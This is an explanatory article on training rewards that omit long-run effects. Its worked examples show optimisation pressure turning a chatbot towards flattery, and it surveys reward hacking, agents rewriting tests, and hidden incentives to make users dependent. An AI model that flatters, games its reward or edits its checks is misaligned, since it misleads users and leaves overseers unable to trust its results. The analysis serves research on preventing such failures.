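# Training rewards that leave out long-run effects, and when the omission changes what an AI system learns

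## How a training reward stands in for results after deployment

In reinforcement learning, an AI system produces an output, a person or a program scores it with a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the system to make outputs with higher rewards more likely. Developers use this method in the later stages of training the large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants. A training run needs a great many rewards, so each has to arrive quickly and depend on something that can be checked soon after the output, such as a reader's rating, a correct answer, or the score at the end of a game. But developers often want results that show only later. A tutoring system should leave pupils better prepared for an exam next month, and medical advice should still look sound after the patient has followed it for a year. A reward that arrives within a minute leaves out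 such effects. This omission changes what the system learns in some cases but not in others.

### Policy, reward and episode

Training adjusts the policy, a rule (here usually a neural network) that turns an input into a probability for each possible output or action. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses the example of a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. The thermostat reads the temperature, switches the heater on or off, and receives a reward. It switches at random at first, but over many rounds training makes "on" more likely in a cold room and "off" more likely in a warm one, because those choices bring more reward.

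Each round is an episode: the stretch of interaction over which training adds up the rewards and credits them to the policy. In symbols, training looks for the policy π that makes this sum as large as possible on average:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

Here s_t is the situation at step t, a_t is the action, r is the reward for that action, and T is the number of steps in the episode. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. A reward counts for less with every step of delay unless γ = 1, in which case it counts in full whenever it arrives within the episode. The horizon, meaning how far ahead rewards still affect the optimisation, depends on both T and γ.

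Language models usually train on much shorter episodes, each consisting of one prompt and one response, with a single reward for the whole response and no discounting. The next prompt comes from a dataset and doesn't depend on what a user might have replied. Lambert notes that developers can treat a conversation of several turns as a longer episode, but in the standard setup the sum of rewards has only one term, r(x, y), for prompt x and response y.

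Training of this kind starts from a network that can already write, and developers often subtract a penalty from the reward for moving far from that starting network. This is called the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It limits the optimisation pressure, which is how far training moves the network from its starting point towards higher reward. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that some recent projects leave the penalty out.

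### Ratings and automated checks

Rewards for language models come mostly from two sources. One is human opinion, and the method that uses it is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Raters see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to predict the picks. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes the usual recipe, which fits a Bradley–Terry model to pairs of a chosen response y_c and a rejected response y_r:

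$$P(y_c \text{ preferred to } y_r) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r))}}$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of winning the comparison, while a response that scores two points higher than the other has about an 88 per cent chance. Once fitted, the reward model can score responses that no person has read. Lambert reports that for InstructGPT, the precursor to ChatGPT, OpenAI used 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning that followed.

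The other source of reward is a program. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward is 1 if the response passes a check and 0 if it fails. The check may compare a mathematical answer with a reference answer or, as *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) mentions, run unit tests, which are small programs that execute a piece of code and compare its result with the expected one. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RLVR, recommends automated checks wherever a task allows them, because a program returns the same score every time and costs almost nothing to run. Open-ended helpfulness mostly can't be checked this way, so the learned reward model is still useful there.

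Large developers combine several kinds of reward signal. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer among the things its reward signals try to capture. The April 2025 update of GPT-4o added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. These clicks reflect real use more closely than a hired rater's choices do, but a user may still click before acting on the answer.

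### Splitting the objective

Let U(x, y) stand for the deployment objective: how good response y to prompt x turns out to be by the developer's own standard, with later consequences counted in. Let R(x, y) be the proxy reward, the score that training maximises in its place. Then

$$U(x,y) = R(x,y) + D(x,y)$$

where D is the omitted effect, the part of the value that the score leaves out. Since later events are uncertain, U and D are averages over what might happen.

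The equation defines D by subtraction, so it cannot turn out false. It assumes only that U and R share a scale, and choosing that scale takes some judgement because a rating of four out of five and a repaired ceiling have no natural common unit. D can be large. For example, a response can score 1 and do its user harm equivalent to 10. D can also be related to R. A clear explanation may please the rater and also help the pupil a month later, while a soothing answer may please the rater because it hides bad news. There may be no way to measure D at all. Naming the missing part is useful mainly because one can then ask how D varies from one output to another.

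Two other papers use nearly the same quantity as D. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), defines the "proxy gap" as the true objective minus the proxy. *Take Goodhart Seriously*, by Maier, Maier and David (2025), subtracts the true objective from the proxy, so its discrepancy is D with the sign reversed. Both versions cover every difference between score and goal, including plain scoring mistakes. Omitted effects are a narrower class, limited to real consequences that count towards U and never enter R.

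### Where a later effect drops out

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot to draft a letter to the landlord about a leaking ceiling. The training episode ends with the draft. Two weeks later, the landlord may send a plumber, or take offence and do nothing, but the sum of rewards used in training includes neither outcome. In the standard setup, the episode also excludes the tenant's next message, such as "this sounds too aggressive". Setting the discount factor γ to 1 does not bring these later events into the sum, because γ only weights rewards that are already in it.

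Discounting keeps a delayed effect in the sum but reduces its weight. Suppose the thermostat keeps the room at exactly 70°F by switching the boiler on and off every minute, which wears the boiler out. Its reward subtracts the repair bill on the day the boiler fails. With one step per minute and a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a bill that arrives a day later counts for less than a millionth of its size. The policy will therefore learn almost nothing from the repair cost, even though the designer included it in the reward. This problem mainly affects machines that act over many steps, since language-model training usually doesn't use discounting.

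When the reward comes from ratings, it can include later effects, but only as the rater's guess. For example, someone asks whether to confront a sister over an unpaid loan, and a rater who knows neither of them compares two replies. The rater may well consider what will happen at the next family dinner. If so, R includes that forecast, and D contains only the forecasting error, which can be small for an experienced rater and large for a hurried one. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that such single-session comparisons give too much weight to how supportive a reply feels, while regret or progress towards a goal shows only over days, weeks or longer. Platforms rarely find out whether a conversation helped with the problem that prompted it.

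A training reward can omit even an effect that appears quickly, if nobody measures it or if it falls on people who aren't asked for a rating. A job seeker who uses a chatbot to send out three hundred tailored applications may rate every one of them highly, but the recruiters who have to read them give no ratings. Anderson and colleagues write that effects on other people "remain mostly invisible" when training aims at the current user's satisfaction. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) describes the same problem in traffic control, where a city that measures speed only on its highways can improve its figures by pushing congestion into side streets. Effects on a whole community are even harder to measure. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the example of a recommendation system whose designers can measure advertising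 revenue easily, the quality of engagement with some difficulty, and community well-being hardly at all, so they leave well-being out.

A reward can leave out the same effect for several of these reasons at once, and then fixing only one of them achieves little. For example, even if an episode lasted long enough to include the landlord's reply, the reply would not affect the reward unless someone recorded it and gave it a value.

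### Omission and other faults in a reward

Rewards also fail for reasons unrelated to later consequences, such as loopholes in the scoring. A careful observer with a complete recording of the episode could usually tell these failures from omitted effects. The observer would notice a loophole at once, but might see nothing wrong when the reward omits an effect, because the harm happens later or to someone the recording doesn't show.

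The standard example of a loophole comes from a boat racing video game. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) recounts how OpenAI rewarded a system with the game's points, and the system learned to circle a cluster of targets and collect points without ever finishing the race. Pan and colleagues encountered a cruder case in the game Riverraid, where they rewarded a plane for staying alive while shooting as little as possible. Some of their agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the simulator kept running. These agents earned a high reward for doing nothing, though anyone watching the screen could have seen that something was wrong.

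Noisy labels are a different problem. Raters misread, misclick and disagree, but if their errors are independent and unbiased, more ratings reduce their effect. The average of a hundred ratings has a tenth of the random error of one. More ratings of the same kind don't change D. A thousand people who judge the tenant's letter on the day it was written will agree closely on how it reads, but none of them has seen the landlord's answer. Maier and colleagues draw a similar line between estimation error, which comes from limited data, and misspecification, which would remain with unlimited data.

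Tampering means that the system changes the process that produces its score, for instance by rewriting the tests its code must pass. *Soft-SVeRL* describes rewards from automated checkers as reliable and not directly manipulable by the policy. That is reasonable when the checker compares a mathematical answer with a stored solution, but less so when an agent can edit the test files. Wang and colleagues list test rewriting among the known forms of reward hacking. A reward can omit an effect without any tampering, even when the tests are sound and the score is correct in everything it was meant to record.

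Wang and colleagues treat most of these failures as strategies for exploiting one gap. The mathematics supports this grouping, but the remedies differ. A developer can patch the scoring code, buy more labels and lock the test files, and the reward will still leave out later effects. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell distinguish exploited loopholes from features that designers left out because they seemed irrelevant. The two categories sometimes overlap in a single response. For example, a rater who enjoys flattery misjudges the answer when scoring it, and the bad decision that a flattered user makes the next week is an omitted effect.

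### Which omissions matter

No developer can write a reward that omits nothing. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a reward to a contract. An agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but it doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop, and no drafter can provide for every such event. Reward designers likewise may fail to think of a circumstance, decide that covering it would cost too much, or know of no technique for turning it into a reward. They may also leave a gap deliberately and plan to revise the reward once they know more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecification is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

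A developer therefore learns very little from knowing only that a reward leaves something out. Maier and colleagues consider it a plausible default that, for general-purpose systems under strong optimisation, pursuing the proxy ends up working against the goal. Pan and colleagues built nine flawed rewards in four simulated environments, where they could also compute the true reward, and trained systems of different sizes on each. Five of the nine led to policies with low true reward, and the other four did not. Some of the nine gave an aim too little weight rather than omitting it, and the simulators were far simpler than anything a language model encounters in use.

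In two of the nine examples, the reward left out something the researchers counted as part of the goal, but only the first omission did harm. In a simulated epidemic, the reward counted health and economic costs but not political cost. Larger networks learned to impose restrictions early, before the public could see signs of infection, which kept health and economic costs low but raised the political cost. In Riverraid, the reward for staying alive with little shooting left out the game's own points, which served as the true reward. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and still scored points, because the plane collects them by passing checkpoints. What makes an omission harmful, and can a developer tell before the later effects arrive?

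## The conditions under which an omission changes the learned policy

Whether an omission does harm depends on which outputs training makes more common. A short calculation gives the exact answer for idealised training, in which the policy reaches the best possible balance between a high reward and a low KL penalty. The calculation also shows why some large omissions have no effect, and why a reward that looks sound at the start of training can fail later.

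### How training reweights the outputs

Take a single prompt, and let p₀(y) be the probability that the starting policy gives output y. Training looks for new probabilities p that maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{p}[R(y)]-\frac{1}{\lambda}\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_0)$$

The number λ is the optimisation pressure. With a small λ the penalty dominates and the policy hardly moves, while with a large λ the reward dominates. The best choice of p is

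$$p_\lambda(y)=\frac{p_0(y)\,e^{\lambda R(y)}}{Z(\lambda)},\qquad Z(\lambda)=\sum_y p_0(y)\,e^{\lambda R(y)}$$

*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a short proof that p_λ is the unique optimum. In the notation used here, the objective equals (1/λ)[log Z(λ) − KL(p‖p_λ)]. The first term doesn't depend on p, and the KL divergence is zero when p = p_λ and positive otherwise. Under p_λ, each output's probability is its starting probability times a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this as a Bayesian update, with the starting policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Only the product λR matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling the pressure.

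To see what happens to the omitted effect, take the logarithm of p_λ(y) and differentiate with respect to λ. The result is R(y) − E_λ[R], where E_λ is the average under the current policy. An output therefore gains probability as long as its reward is above the current average, and loses probability otherwise. For any quantity f that depends on the output, it follows that

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\mathbb{E}_\lambda[f]=\sum_y f(y)\,p_\lambda(y)\big(R(y)-\mathbb{E}_\lambda[R]\big)=\mathrm{Cov}_\lambda(R,f)$$

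The covariance is positive if outputs with above-average R also tend to have above-average f, and negative if high R tends to come with low f. The covariance of R with itself is its variance. Putting in the omitted effect D, and then the total value U = R + D, gives

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\mathbb{E}_\lambda[D]=\mathrm{Cov}_\lambda(R,D),\qquad \frac{d}{d\lambda}\mathbb{E}_\lambda[U]=\mathrm{Var}_\lambda(R)+\mathrm{Cov}_\lambda(R,D)$$

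Variance is never negative, so the expected reward never falls as λ rises. A developer who watches only the reward will see steady improvement whatever happens to U. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) uses the same identity to describe a proxy that rises while the true value stalls or falls.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a version that covers the whole change from the starting policy to p_λ. The change in any bounded quantity equals its covariance with e^{λR} under the starting policy, divided by Z(λ). They wanted to explain why chatbots agree with users' false beliefs more often after preference training. In their experiments, the reward gap between agreeing and correcting replies predicted the direction of the drift. They also note that practical algorithms only approximate p_λ, most closely when training is near convergence and the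 network is flexible enough.

### An example with three replies

Suppose a user shows a chatbot a business plan with a serious flaw and asks what it thinks. The chatbot can give candid advice, flatter the user or refuse to comment. Raters like candid advice fairly well, but they like flattery more. The reward omits what happens to the business afterwards.

| Reply | Reward R | Omitted effect D | Total value U | Starting probability |
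|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid advice | 0.6 | +0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Flattery | 0.9 | −0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Refusal | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

At λ = 2, the formula multiplies the three starting probabilities by e^1.2, e^1.8 and e^0.4, then rescales them so they add up to one. The same calculation at other pressures gives the following averages, rounded to two decimals.

| λ | Candid | Flattery | Refusal | Average R | Average D | Average U |
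|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.71 | −0.16 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.83 | −0.55 | 0.28 |

At first the policy mostly refuses less often. Some of the probability from refusals goes to candid advice, and total value rises even though flattery also becomes more common. Once few refusals are left, flattery can grow only by replacing candid advice, and the user does worse. Total value peaks just below λ = 1.7 and falls below its starting level at about λ = 3.4. With unlimited pressure the policy would always flatter, and total value would be 0.1.

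Best-of-N selection, which draws N responses from the starting policy and returns the one with the highest reward, has a similar effect. Shapira and colleagues prove a covariance formula for this method too, with a power of each response's reward rank in place of e^{λR}. In the example, choosing the higher-reward draft of two raises total value to 0.685. Choosing from five drafts gives 0.57 and from sixteen only 0.25, because a larger batch is more likely to contain at least one flattering draft.

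### What has to hold for an omission to do harm

If the developer had trained on U instead of R, each output's weight would have had an extra factor of e^{λD}, so the two policies are the same only if every output to the prompt has the same D. At λ = 2, training on R still improved on the starting policy, but it brought the average total value to 0.64, while training on U would have brought it to 0.80. Training leaves users worse off than before only if further conditions hold.

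For the omission to change the learned policy, differences in the omitted long-run effects, D, must correlate with differences in the training reward, R. Suppose a shopping assistant recommends one of two kettles that users like equally well, and the manufacturer later recalls one of them. The recall matters a lot to whoever bought that kettle, but the equal ratings don't train the assistant to recommend the recalled kettle more often. If D rises with R, training improves D as well.

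For total value to fall with further pressure, the loss in D must also outweigh the gain in R. A straight line fitted to D against R for the policy's own outputs has slope Cov(R, D)/Var(R). Total value falls when this slope is below −1, because each extra point of reward then comes with a loss of more than one point of omitted value. In the business-plan example, the slope is −0.3 at the start, −1.2 at λ = 2 and −2.6 at λ = 5. The rewards and consequences of the three replies stay the same, but the slope changes because the policy refuses less often, and it was the refusals that associated higher reward with higher D.

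Checking a reward under the starting policy can therefore be misleading. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward under a base policy, and reward hacking as optimisation that leaves the true reward lower than it was under that policy. In the example, R has a correlation of 0.43 with total value under the starting policy, but optimising R still leads to reward hacking by this definition once λ exceeds about 3.4.

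The policy also has to be able to produce the harmful output. If p₀(y) is exactly zero, training cannot raise it. But Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a language model normally gives every permitted sequence of words some positive probability, so the practical limit is whether a training run ever samples the output. If one response in a million is flattering and a run samples a hundred thousand, training will probably never reward flattery directly. The model may still learn it gradually, from milder responses that lead in the same direction.

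Rarity gives less protection than it might seem to. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, work through a model with one good output, worth 0, and a set of rare bad ones, each worth −1, to which the surrogate mistakenly gives a positive score m. If the bad outputs together have starting probability ε, they make up half of the trained policy's output at

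$$\lambda=\frac{1}{m}\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

With m = 0.5 and bad outputs at one in a thousand, this pressure is 13.8. With bad outputs at one in a million it is 27.6, so making them a thousand times rarer only doubles the pressure needed. The surrogate still looks excellent on ordinary samples. In the one-in-a-thousand case, its mean squared error is about 0.002, and a developer has to label a thousand responses on average to find one bad one. Dandapanthula and colleagues therefore propose collecting expert labels on outputs that the optimised model might favour, instead of on typical outputs from the starting model.

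Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that wrong rewards on improbable outputs have a negligible effect on policy-gradient training, the usual method for language models, which adjusts the network in small steps towards higher expected reward. Their guarantee covers a training run of fixed length and requires the starting probability to be exponentially small in that length. This is consistent with the earlier result. If a harmful output is very rare at the start, its effect on training is delayed, but the delay grows only with the logarithm of its rarity.

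How much optimization pressure it takes for an omission to change the learned policy depends on the case, and the distance from the starting policy is a poor guide. *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) shows that the KL distance grows at the rate λ·Var(R), which doesn't include D. Wahi observes that a policy can move far in directions where the score is accurate, and that a small move can be enough for it to concentrate on a fault in the score near the starting policy.

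### Correlations within a prompt and across prompts

Developers with data from many prompts can get the wrong sign if they check a reward by asking whether highly rated conversations tend to turn out well. Suppose half of the prompts ask for a recipe in metric units and half ask whether to invest one's savings in a cousin's restaurant. For each prompt, the policy is equally likely to give a plain or a flattering reply.

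| Prompt | Reply | R | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | Plain | 0.8 | +0.5 |
| Recipe | Flattering | 0.9 | +0.3 |
| Restaurant | Plain | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| Restaurant | Flattering | 0.4 | −0.5 |

Over all four replies the correlation between R and D is about +0.90. Recipe conversations get good ratings and end well, while conversations about the restaurant get poor ratings and often end badly. For both prompts, however, the flattering reply has the higher reward and the worse consequences. The pooled covariance is the sum of two parts:

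$$\mathrm{Cov}(R,D)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}(R,D\mid x)\big]+\mathrm{Cov}_x\big(\mathbb{E}[R\mid x],\,\mathbb{E}[D\mid x]\big)$$

In this example, the average covariance within prompts is −0.005 and the covariance between prompts is +0.1. Training acts on the within-prompt part, because the policy chooses its reply but not the question. Adding the same amount to every reward for one prompt multiplies the top and bottom of the formula for p_λ by the same factor, so p_λ does not change. This is why the average over prompts in Shapira and colleagues is an average of within-prompt covariances. The within-prompt variance of R is only 0.0025, too small to offset the covariance of −0.005, so total value falls from the start of training despite the strong positive correlation in the pooled data.

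To get the sign right, a developer has to compare different replies to the same prompt, or to prompts so similar that the difference doesn't matter. Deployment logs rarely contain such comparisons, since each user usually gets one reply. Statistical surrogacy is a separate question, about whether an early measurement predicts a later outcome across people. Real training also departs somewhat from the formula, because a single network handles all prompts and what it learns from one can change its replies to others.

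### Omissions that do no harm

In the simplest case, an omission is harmless because D is the same for every output. If each reply to a given question uses about the same amount of electricity, leaving the electricity bill out of the reward doesn't change which reply the policy learns to give. Wahi makes the same point about a score that differs from the true reward by a constant.

An omission that varies between outputs can also be harmless, if adding D wouldn't change their order. The covariance of R and U is half the average of (R(y) − R(y′))(U(y) − U(y′)) over pairs of outputs drawn independently from the policy. If R and U rank the outputs to a prompt in the same order, none of these products is negative, so the covariance isn't negative either and more pressure never lowers total value. For example, a reward for code that passes its tests may omit how easy the code is to maintain. If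 the programs that pass more tests are also better overall, training on the tests can't reduce total value, although training on both would make better use of the same pressure. At very high pressure, only the top of the ranking matters, because the policy almost always gives the output with the highest R.

In tasks with many steps, an omitted effect can also cancel itself out. Suppose the omitted effect of moving from situation s to situation s′ has the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where γ is the discount factor and Φ, called the potential, assigns a number to each situation. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that adding such a term to a reward, or taking it away, leaves the optimal policies unchanged. In the discounted sum over an episode, each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, except at the two ends:

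$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The policy doesn't choose the starting situation s₀, so if the last term vanishes, or has the same value however the episode ends, the total is the same for every way of behaving. Consider a coding agent that creates temporary files as it works, with γ = 1 and Φ equal to minus the number of temporary files. The omitted effect subtracts one point for each file the agent creates and adds the point back when the agent deletes the file. If every episode starts and ends with no temporary files, these points cancel and the reward can safely omit them.

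If the agent can finish with the directory still full, the sum does not cancel, and the remaining term reflects the mess left for the next programmer. This is a serious limitation when the omitted effects come after the episode ends. In ordinary language-model training, where episodes have a single step, Φ(s_T) can differ for every response, so the cancellation offers almost no protection. The discount factor in Φ's formula must also match the one in the objective, and the starting situations must not depend on earlier behaviour. This last condition fails if the policy's outputs return to it through later data. The result also does not apply to a reward that uses Φ(s′) as a forecast of later value without subtracting Φ(s).

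### What the theorems on incomplete rewards assume

The covariance formula doesn't explain why R and D should work against each other. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give one reason. The things in the reward and the things left out may need the same resources. In their model, the state of the world has L attributes, people want more of each, and a constraint limits how much of them can exist together. The reward depends on fewer than L attributes, and a machine keeps changing the world to increase it. If this process settles down, every attribute missing from the reward ends at its lowest possible level. Otherwise the machine could lower a missing attribute a little more and use the freed resources to raise the reward.

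In their recommendation example, total utility is the sum of advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being, and the squares of these four values can't add up to more than 100. If no value can go below zero, the best mix has 5 of each, for a total of 20. Suppose the system starts with 3 each of revenue and engagement and 6.4 each of diversity and well-being, for a total of 18.8, and its reward counts only revenue and engagement. Shifting resources towards these two can at first raise the total to 20. But the reward keeps rising past that point, until revenue and engagement each reach about 7.1 and the other two fall to zero, which lowers the total to about 14.1.

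Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives a condition under which such losses can become arbitrarily large. For every level of utility, the feasible states that reach that level must form a closed and bounded set, so that pushing any attribute far enough makes the world either impossible or undesirable. The condition holds if and only if, for every incomplete reward of the kind they consider, optimisation eventually pushes utility to or below any given level, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. Diminishing returns help produce this situation, because each further unit of a rewarded attribute adds less utility but still takes resources from the other attributes.

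The theorem assumes a fixed reward and optimisation that continues to the limit. It applies most naturally where attributes compete for a limited resource. If a hospital limits discharge notes to one page and rewards complete billing details, the notes will eventually leave out something the family doctor needed. Without the page limit, the extra billing details need not displace anything else. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that if the machine holds constant the attributes missing from the reward, and the reward values the rest as people do, increasing the reward also increases utility.

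Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), ask instead whether a proxy could ever rank two policies in the opposite order to the true reward. If it could, they call the pair of rewards hackable. In one of their examples, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner cares equally about all three. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A reward that counts the attic and the bedroom but omits the kitchen is not hackable, because no plan that scores higher than another is worse for the owner, though the robot may still leave the kitchen dirty. If the kitchen were worth one and a half times as much as either of the other rooms, the same reward would become hackable, since it would rank cleaning only the attic above cleaning only the kitchen.

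The robot in this example follows fixed plans. When policies can instead choose actions with any probabilities, Skalse and colleagues prove that two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. This result still holds when only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy are considered. But for any finite set of policies in which at least two behave differently, some informative proxy is unhackable without being equivalent to the true reward.

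A pair can be hackable even in the harmless case, where R and U rank the outputs in the same order. Suppose three outputs have R equal to 0, 1 and 2, and U equal to 0, 1.9 and 2. A policy that always gives the middle output has an average R of 1 and an average U of 1.9. Another policy that gives the top output 60 per cent of the time and the bottom output otherwise averages 1.2 on both. The second policy has a higher R but a lower U, so the pair is hackable. Yet training that follows p_λ never lowers U, wherever it starts. The theorem compares all possible policies, whereas the covariance formula follows only the ones that training passes through. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is "arguably too strict", and that a hackable reward is far from certain to lead to hacking. The theorem rules out a general guarantee, but it doesn't show how likely a particular reward is to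 fail.

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often optimising an imperfect proxy first raises the true reward and then lowers it. They built small simulated worlds, such as grids, trees and random networks of states, drew pairs of random rewards, and blended each pair in different proportions to make proxies at varying distances from the true reward. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of 30,400 cases. The figure depends on how they drew the worlds and rewards, so it is weak evidence about language models, but it shows that the drop doesn't require a carefully contrived example. The drop affected shortsighted agents less.

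Karwowski and colleagues explain this geometrically. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, so each policy is a point in a shape with flat sides and corners. The expected value of any reward changes linearly across this shape. If the angle between the true reward and the proxy is less than 90 degrees, moving from the interior in the direction that raises the proxy fastest improves both at first. Once the policy reaches a side, it has to move along it, and the proxy may then keep rising while the true reward falls. For the three replies to the business plan, the shape is a triangle with a reply at each corner. The policy first moves away from the refusal corner. Near the opposite side, it can only move along the edge from candid advice to flattery, where R rises and U falls. Karwowski and colleagues also derive a rule that uses a known bound on the angle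 between the two rewards to stop training before the true reward falls.

### Recent results on errors, success criteria and outcomes

The formula for p_λ gives the end point of idealised training, but not how long training takes to reach it. Shang and colleagues study the path policy gradients take and find that some wrong rewards speed up progress towards the true goal. In the simplest version of their model, a response gains strength in proportion to its current probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. Suppose a half-working program has probability 0.3 and a reward 0.2 above average, while a correct program has probability 0.001 and a reward 0.8 above average. The half-working program initially gains strength 75 times as fast. Shang and colleagues prove that such mediocre outputs can hold up training for an arbitrarily long time.

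Leaving something valuable out of the reward can therefore help. A half-working program may save its user an hour, but if the policy is much more likely to write such programs than correct ones, giving them no reward can lead it to write correct programs sooner. Shang and colleagues also find that a wrong reward usually matters little if it is below the starting policy's average reward. In the business-plan example this average is 0.51, so training would reduce refusals whether raters scored them at 0.2 or 0.4.

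Their proofs assume exact gradients, a single prompt and a much simpler policy than a neural network. As a practical test, they designed measures of reward-model accuracy that give more weight to harmful errors. These measures were usually better than ordinary ranking accuracy at predicting a language model's performance after training, although the correlation was sometimes still weak.

Another common method is to sample many responses, keep the successful ones and train the policy to imitate them. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves that an exact round of this procedure can't reduce the success rate. It improves the policy cautiously, and hardly changes it if all actions succeed about equally often. The guarantee covers only what the developer counts as success. If output y succeeds with probability q(y), imitation changes its probability from p₀(y) to p₀(y)q(y)/E[q].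 The average omitted effect D then changes by Cov(q, D)/E[q], which can be negative.

If the rewards in the business-plan example are the chances of a thumbs-up, one round of imitation raises total value from 0.61 to 0.68. After three rounds total value is back to 0.61, and after ten it is 0.18, though the thumbs-up rate rises every round. Russo also warns about thresholds, where the developer counts any score above a cutoff as a success. Thresholds can produce larger improvements but risk moving away from the true objective. If the rewards are fixed scores and the cutoff is 0.5, imitation removes the refusals and raises total value to 0.79. With a cutoff of 0.8, only flattery passes, and a single round lowers total value to 0.1.

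Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that rewarding outcomes directly can be dangerous when the reward is imperfect. In their model, a very capable agent knows its environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. They compare the result with two baselines. The first is a policy chosen without any knowledge of the environment or the designer's wishes, such as an untrained network, which is useless but does little damage. The second is skilled optimisation of a reward unrelated to those wishes, which they expect to be much worse because the agent would rearrange the world for an arbitrary purpose. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between the two baselines.

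Marklund and colleagues conclude that, under their conditions, a designer who wants to avoid catastrophe with a fixed reward of this kind would have to supply an impractically large amount of information about what people value. In one of their examples, a coding agent manages the software of an energy grid and is rewarded based on outages and periodic simulation tests. Random changes to the code would probably never get past review, so causing serious harm would take considerable skill. They also show that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and produces valuable results, much as total value in the business-plan example was highest at moderate pressure.

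Their agent optimises perfectly against a reward that nobody revises, so it is very unlike a chatbot trained with a KL penalty and a fixed budget. Still, their argument bears on the obvious remedy of adding later outcomes to the reward. A coding agent whose reward depends on next month's outages has a reason to plan for next month, and its plans can also affect whatever the outage count leaves out, such as the cost of electricity or the engineers' workload.

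## Effects outside the reward that return through data and model selection

The covariance formula assumes that training changes only the replies, while the prompts and raters stay fixed. Over months of use, the replies can change the prompts and raters too. Suppose an AI homework helper writes out complete solutions, and some pupils come to depend on them. These pupils stop attempting the exercises, come back more often and rate complete solutions even higher. No reward for a single conversation counts this dependence, but it can still shape what the system learns, because the next round of training draws on conversations with these pupils and the developer may choose between model versions by how often people return.

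*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the term auto-induced distribution shift for a change in an algorithm's inputs that the algorithm itself causes. When a crash predictor trained on summer data is used in snow, the shift isn't auto-induced, because the predictor didn't cause the snow. Auto-induced shift can change who uses a system or what existing users want from it. It can also be desirable, as when a collision alarm makes drivers brake, preventing the crash it predicted. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) relates such feedback to performative prediction, the study of models that change the population they are trained on.

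### Present, hidden and pursued incentives

A system can change its users even if training never favoured the change. Krueger and colleagues therefore distinguish the change from an incentive to cause it. An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would raise performance. It is revealed to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would come to show the behaviour more often than chance, and hidden otherwise. A learner pursues the incentive if it shows the behaviour. A learner may fail to pursue a revealed incentive because its network is too small or its training run too short.

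The homework helper has an incentive to make pupils dependent, because doing so would raise later ratings. The incentive stays hidden if training credits each reply only with the rating for that conversation. Developers routinely hide incentives in this way. For example, a model could raise its test score by memorising the test questions, so developers keep those questions out of the training data.

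A system can still show a behaviour by accident when the incentive for it is hidden. Hiding the incentive also doesn't train the system to keep people's preferences as they are. Krueger and colleagues consider this an advantage, since people should be free to change their minds in response to good arguments. They worry that a developer may not know that an incentive is present, or what is hiding it. A change in the training procedure could then reveal the incentive even though the reward stays the same.

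### Two unit tests

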